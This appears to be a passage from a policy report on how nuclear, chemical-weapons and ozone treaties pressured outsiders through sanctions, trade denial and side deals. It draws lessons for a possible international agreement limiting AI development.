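Still, neither India nor Pakistan is known to have exploded a nuclear device since May 1998. India's moratorium began before the resolution, so the resolution cannot have caused it. India had finished its planned tests, and Pakistan had matched them and had little reason to continue if India did not. Self-interest alone does not explain as easily why the moratoria have lasted. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped to run India's tests, said that its hydrogen bomb had performed well below its design and that the country needed to test again. The government disputed this and did not test. By then another test would have endangered India's new nuclear trade and perhaps led Pakistan to test too. Most likely, both countries stopped for their own reasons, and the penalties they expected for resuming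 tests helped to deter them from doing so.

Threats may also have had some effect before 1998. In December 1995 American officials confronted India over test preparations that their satellites had photographed. The Indian government did not go ahead, though its reasons are disputed. Morrow and Carriere think fear of sanctions may have delayed India's and Pakistan's tests by many years. That would fit Drezner's point that successful threats mostly work before anyone carries them out.

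The timing in the Indian case points to a problem for members of an AI agreement. A developer that has just finished training a model gives up almost nothing by agreeing to pause, and members can learn very little from the pause until the date when the developer would have started training its next model.

### North Korea: a freeze, an exit and a demand to return

North Korea did not let inspectors start work until 1992, seven years after it joined the NPT. They found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to examine two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider but made no threats, and the United States opened talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal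 the day before it was due to take effect.

A worse crisis came in 1994, when North Korea unloaded spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze the reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and the construction of two much larger reactors, and let inspectors stay to monitor the freeze. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern reactors that were less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its earlier plutonium until the key nuclear parts of those reactors were due for delivery.

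The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, another way to produce material for a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

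Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea conduct no more tests, retract its withdrawal from the treaty, and return to the treaty and to safeguards (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of United Nations Security Council Measure 1718*). Unlike in 1998, the Council imposed sanctions at once, under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows enforcement, and set up a committee to track them (UN News, *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*).

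Within a year North Korea had closed Yongbyon again, under a deal that gave it fuel oil and released about $25 million held in a Macau bank. In June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The two sides then disagreed over how to verify what else it had. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second device in May. It tested again in 2013, twice in 2016 and in September 2017. It has not returned to the treaty, and SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

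One view is that pressure drove North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, and again in 2003 after oil shipments stopped. In the years between, when the United States was paying and had put its threats aside, North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon. The United States was also slow to deliver the reactors it had promised. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, and by then Bush had put North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. The North Korean government could well have concluded that it would be penalized whatever it did.

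The rival view is that North Korea had always meant to build nuclear weapons. It started on its reactor before it joined the NPT, and it hid its plutonium work before anyone threatened sanctions. In the late 1990s, while it was still receiving the fuel oil, it was getting enrichment technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

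The enrichment work is hard to reconcile with the view that North Korea was satisfied with the deal until pressure drove it out, although it might have wanted insurance if it expected the deal to collapse. Pressure probably explains when North Korea left better than why it wanted a bomb. But even if North Korea never intended to give up the option of building one, the Agreed Framework achieved something substantial, because the two larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of weapons a year, were never finished. Members of an agreement can sometimes slow an outsider even when they have no hope of changing its goals.

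The US representative said in 2006 that the resolution was a message to "other would be proliferators" as well as to North Korea (US State Department, 2006). Talbott had likewise defended the 1998 sanctions as a way to discourage others and to keep faith with countries that had given up nuclear weapons. These aims are reasonable, but they make it harder to assure the target that compliance will end the penalty. Governments that impose a penalty as an example to others have a reason to keep it in place after the target complies, and the target knows this.

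### Iran: from zero enrichment to limits and back

Iran says that the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear technology includes enrichment. But the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel, at below 5% enrichment, or bomb material, at about 90%. After inspectors uncovered years of undeclared work, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in 2003 to suspend enrichment voluntarily while they negotiated. It restarted in stages in 2005 and 2006, after rejecting a European offer that would have required it to give up making its own fuel.

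The Security Council adopted Resolution 1696 on 31 July 2006, turning a request from the IAEA into a binding demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, including research, within a month or face possible sanctions. The vote was 14 to 1, according to the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006). Iran had argued that neither the IAEA nor any country had the right to stop a civilian programme, but according to the Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006), the resolution undercut this defence. In June, the Council's permanent members and Germany had also offered Iran help with modern reactors, a guaranteed fuel supply and better trade. Iran did not comply by the deadline, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions starting that December.

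| Date | Terms | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | Voluntary suspension just ended | 164 | under 5% |
| November 2013 | UN demand for zero enrichment | about 19,000 | 20% |
| January 2016 | Limits under the 2015 deal | about 6,100 | 3.67% |
| June 2025 | Iran no longer observing the limits | about 20,000, many of them faster models | 60% |

Iran's centrifuge program kept growing through seven years of demands and sanctions, but these may not have caused the growth. Iran had planned a hall for about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz before the Council became involved, so the rise to 19,000 is better evidence that the program continued than that it sped up.

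In 2013 the Obama administration dropped the demand that Iran stop all enrichment and accepted that it might keep a small programme under close inspection. That November Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% and to install no more centrifuges, in exchange for a limited easing of sanctions. The full agreement of July 2015 cut the number of installed centrifuges by about two thirds. It also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for fifteen years, with extensive inspections. In return, the UN lifted its sanctions on condition that Iran kept to the agreement.

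Iran's circumstances had changed along with Washington's demand. American and European sanctions on oil and banking had roughly halved Iran's oil exports since 2011. In June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation. His election can't be the whole explanation, because secret talks with the Americans in Oman had begun before it, and his government refused zero enrichment just as the previous one had. The oil sanctions very probably made Iran keener to settle, but it is doubtful that they would have produced a settlement if Washington had not reduced its demand.

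Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He restored the sanctions, and his administration again demanded an end to all enrichment. Iran was now being penalized even though it had kept to the limits, so *b* in the earlier inequality was close to *a*. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then broke them one at a time. In December 2020 its parliament ordered enrichment to 20%, and less access for inspectors unless sanctions were eased. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

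The parliament's conditional order points to a motive for speeding up that the race models leave out. Iran was acquiring bargaining chips, at a pace it could adjust, so that the sanctions would also hurt the side imposing them. It was not trying to finish before anyone could stop it. A developer under pressure to pause could do the same by announcing a larger training run and offering to cancel it.

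To deal with failures of this kind, the 2015 agreement let any participant restore the UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But such a clause cannot make a large trading partner apply a penalty. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force. A year later, both were opposing an attempt to revive the committee that supervises the sanctions, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).

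Iran shut inspectors out of its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against, and Iran replied that it would accept inspections again only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian politicians are openly discussing whether to leave the NPT, and members of parliament debated it in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The foreign ministry says Iran has not decided to leave, as Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports. If Iran did leave, the inspectors would lose their legal right of access.

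### Why some activities stopped

All four governments at some point stopped some of the nuclear work that other countries objected to, but none accepted everything the Security Council asked. India and Pakistan stopped testing nuclear devices but kept making them. North Korea stopped making plutonium at Yongbyon, and Iran dismantled most of its centrifuges but kept the ability to build more. Each government could accept these limits without accepting permanent inferiority or giving up the option of a weapon. The demands they ignored would have taken away that option or, in Iran's case, the enrichment it regarded as a right.

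North Korea and Iran also restrained their nuclear work in exchange for benefits, which the other side provided in stages while the restraint lasted. This gave both parties something to withhold, but it also meant that neither freeze lasted long once Washington stopped providing the benefits. In 2002 Washington believed it had grounds for stopping, while in 2018 it left a deal that inspectors said Iran was keeping. Both times, the president who stopped had inherited the deal from a predecessor of the other party. The same could happen to an American promise to lift chip controls in exchange for a pause, so a foreign government would be sensible to ask for something that the next president could not take back.

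Whether a suspension holds also depends on how easily others can detect the activity. Seismometers pick up an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and inspectors can seal a reactor. Enrichment is harder to detect because it takes place in ordinary-looking buildings, and North Korea worked on it despite its freeze. A training run in a data centre is closer to enrichment than to a test explosion, so a demand to stop training would require inspectors, who would need the outsider's consent.

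These disputes are famous partly because the demands mostly failed, so they probably make pressure look weaker than it is. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, largely in private, to abandon work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Both gave way, though the United States had to press Taiwan again in 1988. Both depended on American protection and expected to keep depending on it, and Drezner predicts large concessions in that situation.

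## Refusing to trade with non-members: nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

The United States could press South Korea and Taiwan in private because both bought reactors, fuel and weapons from it. Few agreements have a member with that much leverage over every outsider, so members usually have to coordinate what they sell to outsiders and buy from them.

Members of an agreement can refuse to sell an outsider the materials, machines or knowledge that the restricted work needs. This may slow the outsider down even if it never changes its mind, but only while it can neither buy these things elsewhere nor make them itself. Members can also refuse to buy what the outsider produces. The outsider can still carry on with fewer customers, so this refusal matters only if members make up much of its market.

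Refusing to sell usually costs members more than refusing to buy. Members that refuse to sell lose revenue, perhaps to a competitor that has not signed, while refusing to buy often helps their own producers by shutting out foreign rivals. Nuclear suppliers have relied on refusing to sell, and for decades they worried about undercutting one another. Members of the ozone treaty began by refusing to buy, which gave them less to disagree about.

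### Nuclear suppliers close the gaps slowly

The NPT has always allowed members to trade with outsiders. Article III.2, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. An outsider could therefore import a reactor under inspection and run another of its own without inspection. A non-nuclear state that joined had to accept full-scope safeguards, so outsiders got better terms on this point.

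The treaty also didn't specify which equipment it covered. From 1971, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list, partly so that none of them could win orders by asking for fewer guarantees. Exporting anything on the Zangger Committee's "trigger list" to a country outside the treaty triggers safeguards. The buyer must also promise not to use the material in explosives, and not to resell anything to another country outside the treaty that won't accept safeguards on it. These rules aren't legally binding, but the committee's members apply them through their own export laws.

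In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. Suppliers needed stricter rules, but France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the Zangger Committee. American officials feared that other suppliers would drop their restrictions if France undercut them, and they doubted that Japan or West Germany would join a new group without it. France did not want to be seen ganging up on other countries outside the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then secretary of state, won France over by promising that the new group would decide everything by consensus.

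The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Its guidelines covered technology as well as equipment, and called for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. They did not require full-scope safeguards because France opposed them. France accepted common trade rules seventeen years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in return it got rules no stricter than it wanted. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly over the safeguards issue, and met again only after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

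In April 1992, almost eighteen years after India's first nuclear test, the suppliers agreed in Warsaw to sell listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its peaceful nuclear work was under safeguards. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) gives the text, which exempts existing contracts and, in exceptional cases, supplies essential to the safety of existing plants. Russia used both exemptions. It built two large reactors in India under a 1988 agreement, and it cited safety when it sold India fuel in 2001 and 2006.

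### The Tarapur fuel dispute

The US Congress moved faster than the suppliers, making full-scope safeguards a condition of significant American nuclear exports in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act also cut off exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tested a device after 10 March 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), the president could waive either rule if applying it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would endanger national security, though Congress could overrule him.

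This conflicted with an earlier promise. In 1963 the United States had agreed to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and had guaranteed the supply, which it did not normally do. India refused to open its other plants to inspection and objected to new conditions on an old agreement. In June 1980 President Carter approved two shipments totaling 38 tons, over the objections of the American nuclear regulator. Congress could stop the sale only if both chambers objected. The House voted against Carter by 298 to 98, but the Senate backed him by 48 to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. By April 1981 India had received only one of the two shipments, its government told the Indian Parliament (1981).

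In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the supply, India's foreign minister told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982). France did so, and by arranging this the American government got round its own law. China and then Russia later supplied the plant.

The United States had reasons to keep Tarapur supplied. The plant was under safeguards as part of the deal that promised the fuel, so India could argue that a broken promise released it from inspection and from needing American consent before it extracted plutonium from the used fuel. Stopping the fuel might therefore have cut inspectors off from a plant they could already enter. The Cold War also mattered. *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, a paper on American concessions to India, describes how Washington looked for a supplier that would not give Moscow the upper hand and had settled on France by late 1979. Some American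 officials even held that selling reactors gave the United States the most control over how buyers used them, an argument that Sarkar (2018) traces. They claimed that some other country would make the sale anyway. That was correct at Tarapur, though the same claim is convenient for any member that wants to keep trading with an outsider.

### What denial cost India

India was largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years. Until the mid-1990s, its reactors produced a smaller share of their potential output than almost any others in the world, which the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* attributes to the technical difficulties of isolation. Output rose to 85% of capacity in 2001–02, then fell to about 40% in 2008 as uranium ran short. The lack of fuel also delayed a new reactor at Kaiga by about 30 months. According to *Whither Nuclear Power* (2006), India's own uranium could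 support only about 10,000 megawatts of reactors, and only for a few decades.

The World Nuclear Association represents an industry that wants to sell reactors, and India's atomic energy department had its own reasons to blame foreigners. Sceptics point out that the programme had missed its targets before the embargo. RUPE (2010), an Indian research group, notes that the head of the department admitted in 1970 that it had "slipped badly". In 1984, ten years into the embargo, the department promised 10,000 megawatts by 2000, so it evidently believed it could manage without foreign help. In 2000 it had under 3,000. The embargo clearly caused the later fuel shortage, since the reactors were ready to run, but it is much harder to say how much of the rest of the shortfall it caused.

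Meanwhile India learned to do nearly everything itself, from mining uranium and making heavy water to designing reactors and extracting plutonium. It copied and enlarged the Canadian reactor design it already had, and by 2005–06 it was finishing its own 540-megawatt reactors ahead of schedule. Because these plants contained nothing imported under safeguards, inspectors had no right to enter them. In 2017, long after trade had resumed, eight Indian reactors still ran on domestic uranium, while 14 others ran on imported fuel under safeguards.

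Denial therefore slowed India's power programme and moved much of it out of the inspectors' sight. According to the World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT*, much of the purpose had been to persuade India to sign the treaty, which it did not do. India was not the only target, since more than eighty other states had not signed in 1974 either. Nearly all of them have since joined, but most had no weapons programme and gave up little by joining, so their signatures are weaker evidence that trade denial works than they might seem. Signing would have required India to give up the bomb, and the loss of trade never did enough harm to make it do that. However, the shortage of uranium did help persuade India to accept the bargain on which the suppliers' 2008 waiver was based.

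### The states that never started

India's case is well known because India held out. The threat of lost trade may have made other governments give in before anyone imposed sanctions, as Drezner would predict. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) makes this argument about nuclear weapons.

Suppose that twenty governments are each considering a bomb that they value at 50. The United States will certainly punish any that start a programme and leave the others alone. Sixteen depend on American trade and protection and would lose 80 if punished. The other four have few ties to lose and would lose 20. The sixteen never start. The four start and continue after the United States imposes sanctions, because they had already decided that the bomb was worth the loss. A study of only the imposed sanctions would count four failures and no successes, although the threat had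 prevented sixteen of the twenty programmes. This is a *selection effect*, because researchers can observe only the cases in which the threat had already failed.

Miller argues that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law and the United States began to apply them regularly. If he is right, dependence on the United States should make a state less likely to seek the bomb after that date. He tests this with statistics on countries across the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan, and the results fit his argument. In the related thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he reports that dependent states became less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policy existed, that the sanctions imposed mostly failed, and that deterrence explains much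 of the decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

The kind of country seeking nuclear weapons also changed. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), contrasts earlier seekers that had friendly ties to the United States, such as France, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, with the later ones, which were Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The split by date is not exact, because Libya had been trying to get a bomb since about 1970.

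Dependent states also tend to have American protection, and so less need for a bomb of their own, but this does not readily explain why they changed in the late 1970s, since many had that protection well before then. Other changes at about the same time are harder to discount. Dozens of countries joined the NPT in the 1970s, and suppliers became stricter about the most sensitive plants. These changes also most affected countries that bought their nuclear technology from the West. The selection argument is sound, but it is less certain how much of the decline American sanctions caused.

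South Korea is an example of how the threat worked. Its president, Park Chung Hee, started secret nuclear weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of troops. His government arranged to buy a plant for extracting plutonium from a French company. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for South Korea's next power reactor and the whole security relationship. Canada, which was about to sell South Korea a reactor, also pressed its government. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

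Taiwan was already a party to the treaty but was suspected of preparing to defect. It had a Canadian research reactor of the type India had used, and it was trying to acquire the means to extract plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised to give up such work. The United States was not satisfied, and in 1977 it made Taiwan temporarily shut the reactor and dismantle its extraction laboratory.

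Both governments gave way after they had started, which seems to contradict the claim that sanctions fail against existing programmes. Miller argues, based on Taiwan and Pakistan, that a threat can still stop a dependent state that had underestimated how likely the penalty was. Both programmes began before the 1978 law, when a penalty was easier to doubt. South Korea also had a willing alternative supplier in France, as India later did. The difference was that the United States could threaten South Korea's loans and defence, which France could not replace. Refusing to sell one input may therefore matter less than threatening the other things an outsider gets from the same member.

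In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller worries that this kind of deterrence is weakening because American assurances have lost credibility. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped overthrow its ruler. Among other remedies, Miller proposes lifting sanctions faster for governments that comply, and giving Congress a role in deals so that the next president is less likely to abandon them.

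### Chemical weapons: companies press their own government to join

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans a whole class of weapons whose ingredients are often ordinary industrial goods. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and commercial use. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain how trade with non-members differs by schedule.

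| List | Examples | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | sarin, mustard gas | banned |
| Schedule 2: made for peaceful uses, but not in large quantities | thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | banned in both directions since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: may be made in large quantities | phosgene, used in plastics | exports allowed with a certificate |

When a member exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member, the non-member's government must certify that the buyer will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate must also state the chemical's type, quantity and end use, and the name and address of each end user. For the first three years, members could export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members on similar terms. Non-members therefore had time to join before they lost this trade, and companies could point to the deadline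 when talking to their governments.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but by early 1997 the Senate had still not approved it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's lobby group, had helped to work out the inspection rules and wanted the treaty. It warned that staying outside would put as much as $600 million a year in American exports at risk, a figure that opponents disputed. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Trade was only one of the arguments, and the country was already destroying its own chemical weapons under an earlier law. But the threatened ban on trade with non-members led the industry to lobby for inspections of its own plants.

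By 2023 the convention had 193 parties, and the only United Nations members outside it were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. To governments that stay out for such reasons, a ban on trade in thiodiglycol matters little. Syria, which had a large arsenal, joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes. The trade rules brought in countries that wanted to sell chemicals but not most of those that wanted the weapons, which is Miller's selection effect again.

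The bans are also strictest where members lose the least trade. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which companies trade in bulk, members require only a certificate from the non-member's government, even though they distrust that government. The stricter ban, on Schedule 2 chemicals, depends on national laws that many countries were slow to pass. In 2012 only 108 parties, or 57%, told the OPCW, the convention's inspection body, that they had full legislation on Schedule 2 transfers involving non-members.

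### The ozone treaty, step by step

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other substances that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. If only some countries had stopped making them, production could have moved to the others. To prevent this, Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty in stages. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the original wording.

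1. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, members had to stop importing the listed substances from outsiders.
2. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export them to outsiders. An amendment later extended this ban to all members.
3. Within three years, members had to list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, and a ban on importing them from outsiders would follow a year after the list took effect. A member could object to the list and so escape this ban.
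4. Within five years, members had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made *with* the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and could not give new subsidies, credit or insurance for those exports. Technology for recycling or replacing CFCs was exempt, so non-members could still buy what would help them phase out the chemicals.

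In 1993 members concluded that restricting goods made with CFCs was not feasible, because a circuit board cleaned with them carries no trace of them. An AI agreement would face the same problem. Members could perhaps refuse to buy access to an outsider's model, but they could seldom tell whether an outsider's software, drug design or film had been made with such a model.

The eighth paragraph lets members trade with an outsider as if it had joined, if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and it has reported its data. An outsider could thus escape the penalty without joining, which protected members against the charge that they were punishing countries merely for not signing. A note from the Global Atmosphere Division gave outsiders until 31 March 1993 to notify the treaty's secretariat that they complied. Taiwan, which cannot join United Nations treaties,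 cut its use of CFCs in line with the protocol anyway, for fear of losing its export markets.

Later amendments added new substances, and a country that has not accepted the limits on one of them counts as an outsider for that substance, even if it is a member for the others. The current text in UNEP's collection applies this rule to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs but turned out to warm the climate. With such a rule, members can make an agreement stricter over time without first persuading everyone, because trade pressure applies separately to each new limit.

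### Who joined, and what the fund paid for

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It could take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and it now has 198 parties.

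China and India at first stayed out of the protocol. Both expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, and they pointed out that rich countries had done most of the damage. The threat of lost trade did not persuade them to join, perhaps because their home markets were so large. Nor did the ten extra years that the protocol gave developing countries to comply. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the additional cost of switching to other substances. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so joining also gave China and India a say in how it spent the money.

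The trade rules seem to have mattered more for South Korea, which exported cars and electronics to members and could not expect much from the fund. It joined in 1992. Neither trade pressure nor money alone explains why countries joined the treaty. Countries that depended on exports to members had reason to fear the bans, while the two largest holdouts joined after members had offered money.

### Why outsiders believed the threat

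A trade ban usually hurts the country that imposes it, so the target has reason to doubt that the country will carry it out. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), environmental economist Scott Barrett explains why members had reason to enforce the ozone treaty's trade ban. If they had kept buying CFCs from non-members, factories would have moved to those countries, members would have lost the business, and the treaty would have done little to protect the ozone layer. Once most large consumers of CFCs had joined, each was better off enforcing the ban than ignoring it. The ban also protected companies in member countries that were investing in substitutes.

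That reasoning depends on how many countries have joined, which explains why the protocol required a high minimum level of participation before it took effect. Imagine 21 countries, each of which earns 1 from trade with every other. Joining costs 6, and members do not trade with outsiders. If *m* of the other 20 countries have joined, a country gets *m* − 6 by joining and 20 − *m* by staying out, so it gains from joining only if *m* is more than 13. Below that threshold, which Barrett calls a tipping point, members want to leave, and above it the remaining outsiders want to join. If a fund pays 4 of the 6, joining becomes worthwhile once *m* is more than 11, so money and trade pressure reinforce each other. If joining cost more than 20, the last country would stay out even if all the others had joined.

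Joining the ozone treaty required comparatively little sacrifice. Chemical companies could make substitutes, the United States expected the health benefits to exceed the costs many times over, and no country's power depended on CFCs. Members rarely had to apply the trade bans for long, because most of the countries they targeted joined. A good threat should work this way, but as a result nobody knows how members would have behaved toward a large country that refused to join for twenty years.

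### A tariff instead of a ban

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether similar pressure could work for climate change, where the costs are much higher and countries are strongly tempted to free-ride. Members of his imagined club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains by doing so.

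Without a tariff, the club dissolves and every region goes back to doing very little to cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent is enough to bring in almost every region. Higher carbon prices require higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff, the highest that Nordhaus tried, does not bring in every region.

The tariff also solves part of Barrett's problem. A large importer that charges a small tariff usually gains a little, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep the business. Members therefore profit from enforcing the rule, at least until the other side retaliates. Nordhaus leaves retaliation out of his analysis, and he proposes changing trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid countries from retaliating against them. An outsider as large as China or the United States would probably retaliate anyway, and members would then lose money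 by enforcing the rule.

### When refusing to trade could work

An AI agreement would first need the countries that supply what an outsider cannot easily replace. At the start, their participation matters more than the number of signatures, and they need not accept the whole agreement. France, for example, joined the nuclear suppliers' rules while outside the NPT. But each essential supplier can hold out for weaker rules, and if members take years to close the gaps, the outsider can use that time to find other sellers or build its own industry. In AI, the obvious candidate is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but withholding them would carry the same risk that the outsider learns to do without them.

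The coalition must also be large enough at the start to pass the tipping point, and for market pressure the size that matters is its customer base. A group of small countries would offer an AI company too little business to change its plans, however good their laws were, but the United States and the European Union together might offer enough. Members could bar companies that ignore the limits from selling to their governments, banks and hospitals. Their own developers would welcome the reduced competition, much as makers of CFC substitutes did, and would probably report violations. A sales ban would do little against a state programme that sells nothing, or against a model that anyone can download for free.

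Members should also gain by enforcing the rules. American uranium exporters gained nothing from the Tarapur dispute, and France got the business. An import ban spreads the costs more evenly than a refusal to sell, and it gives some companies a reason to defend it. If the agreement has to rely on refusing to sell, members could compensate the supplier that loses most, although none of these three treaties had a fund for this.

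Finally, outsiders need an acceptable way to end the penalty. The ozone treaty offered membership, money and extra time, and it accepted proof of compliance from countries that would not or could not sign. The nuclear suppliers offered India full access only if it gave up its weapons. An AI agreement that required a trailing country to stop where it was would resemble the offer to India. A limit that applied equally to everyone would be closer to the ozone treaty, if outsiders could prove they were complying. Countries did that for CFCs by reporting how much they produced and traded, but AI developers have no equally simple figure to report.

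## Accepting limits without joining: India's nuclear deal and similar arrangements

Between July 2005 and October 2008, India regained the nuclear trade it had lost after its first test, without signing the NPT or giving up any warheads. In exchange, it opened more of its reactors to inspectors and made promises about testing and exports. In this kind of arrangement, an outsider accepts some limits and gets some benefits without joining the agreement. Companies do something similar when they follow rules they have not signed up to.

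### What each side gave

George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the deal on 18 July 2005. Bush wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger, and he dropped the demand Talbott had made after the 1998 tests that India sign the test-ban treaty and stop making bomb material. He promised to ask Congress to change American law and other nuclear suppliers to change their rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards.

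Separating India's civilian and military nuclear programmes was difficult because the weapons programme had grown out of the power programme and was still embedded in it. In March 2006, India's Ministry of External Affairs published a separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, which offered inspectors 14 of the 22 power reactors that India was running or building, not counting breeders. This would raise the inspected share of capacity from 19% to 65% by 2014. A few days before Bush arrived in Delhi to settle the terms, Singh had told parliament to expect 65%, and the United States accepted that figure, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*.

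The change was smaller than it looks from these figures. Inspectors could already enter four of the fourteen reactors. Russia was building another two of the fourteen, at Kudankulam, and had required safeguards on them before the deal. The deal therefore added eight reactors, each of 220 megawatts. But India had built those eight itself, and had not opened any of them to inspectors despite three decades of demands and trade denial.

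India also agreed to shut CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium for its 1974 test, and did so in 2010. It promised to sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian plants, giving inspectors more information and wider access. Its other promises required little change because it was already keeping them. It would continue its moratorium on tests, support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, refuse to sell enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology to countries that lacked it, and match its export controls to the suppliers' lists.

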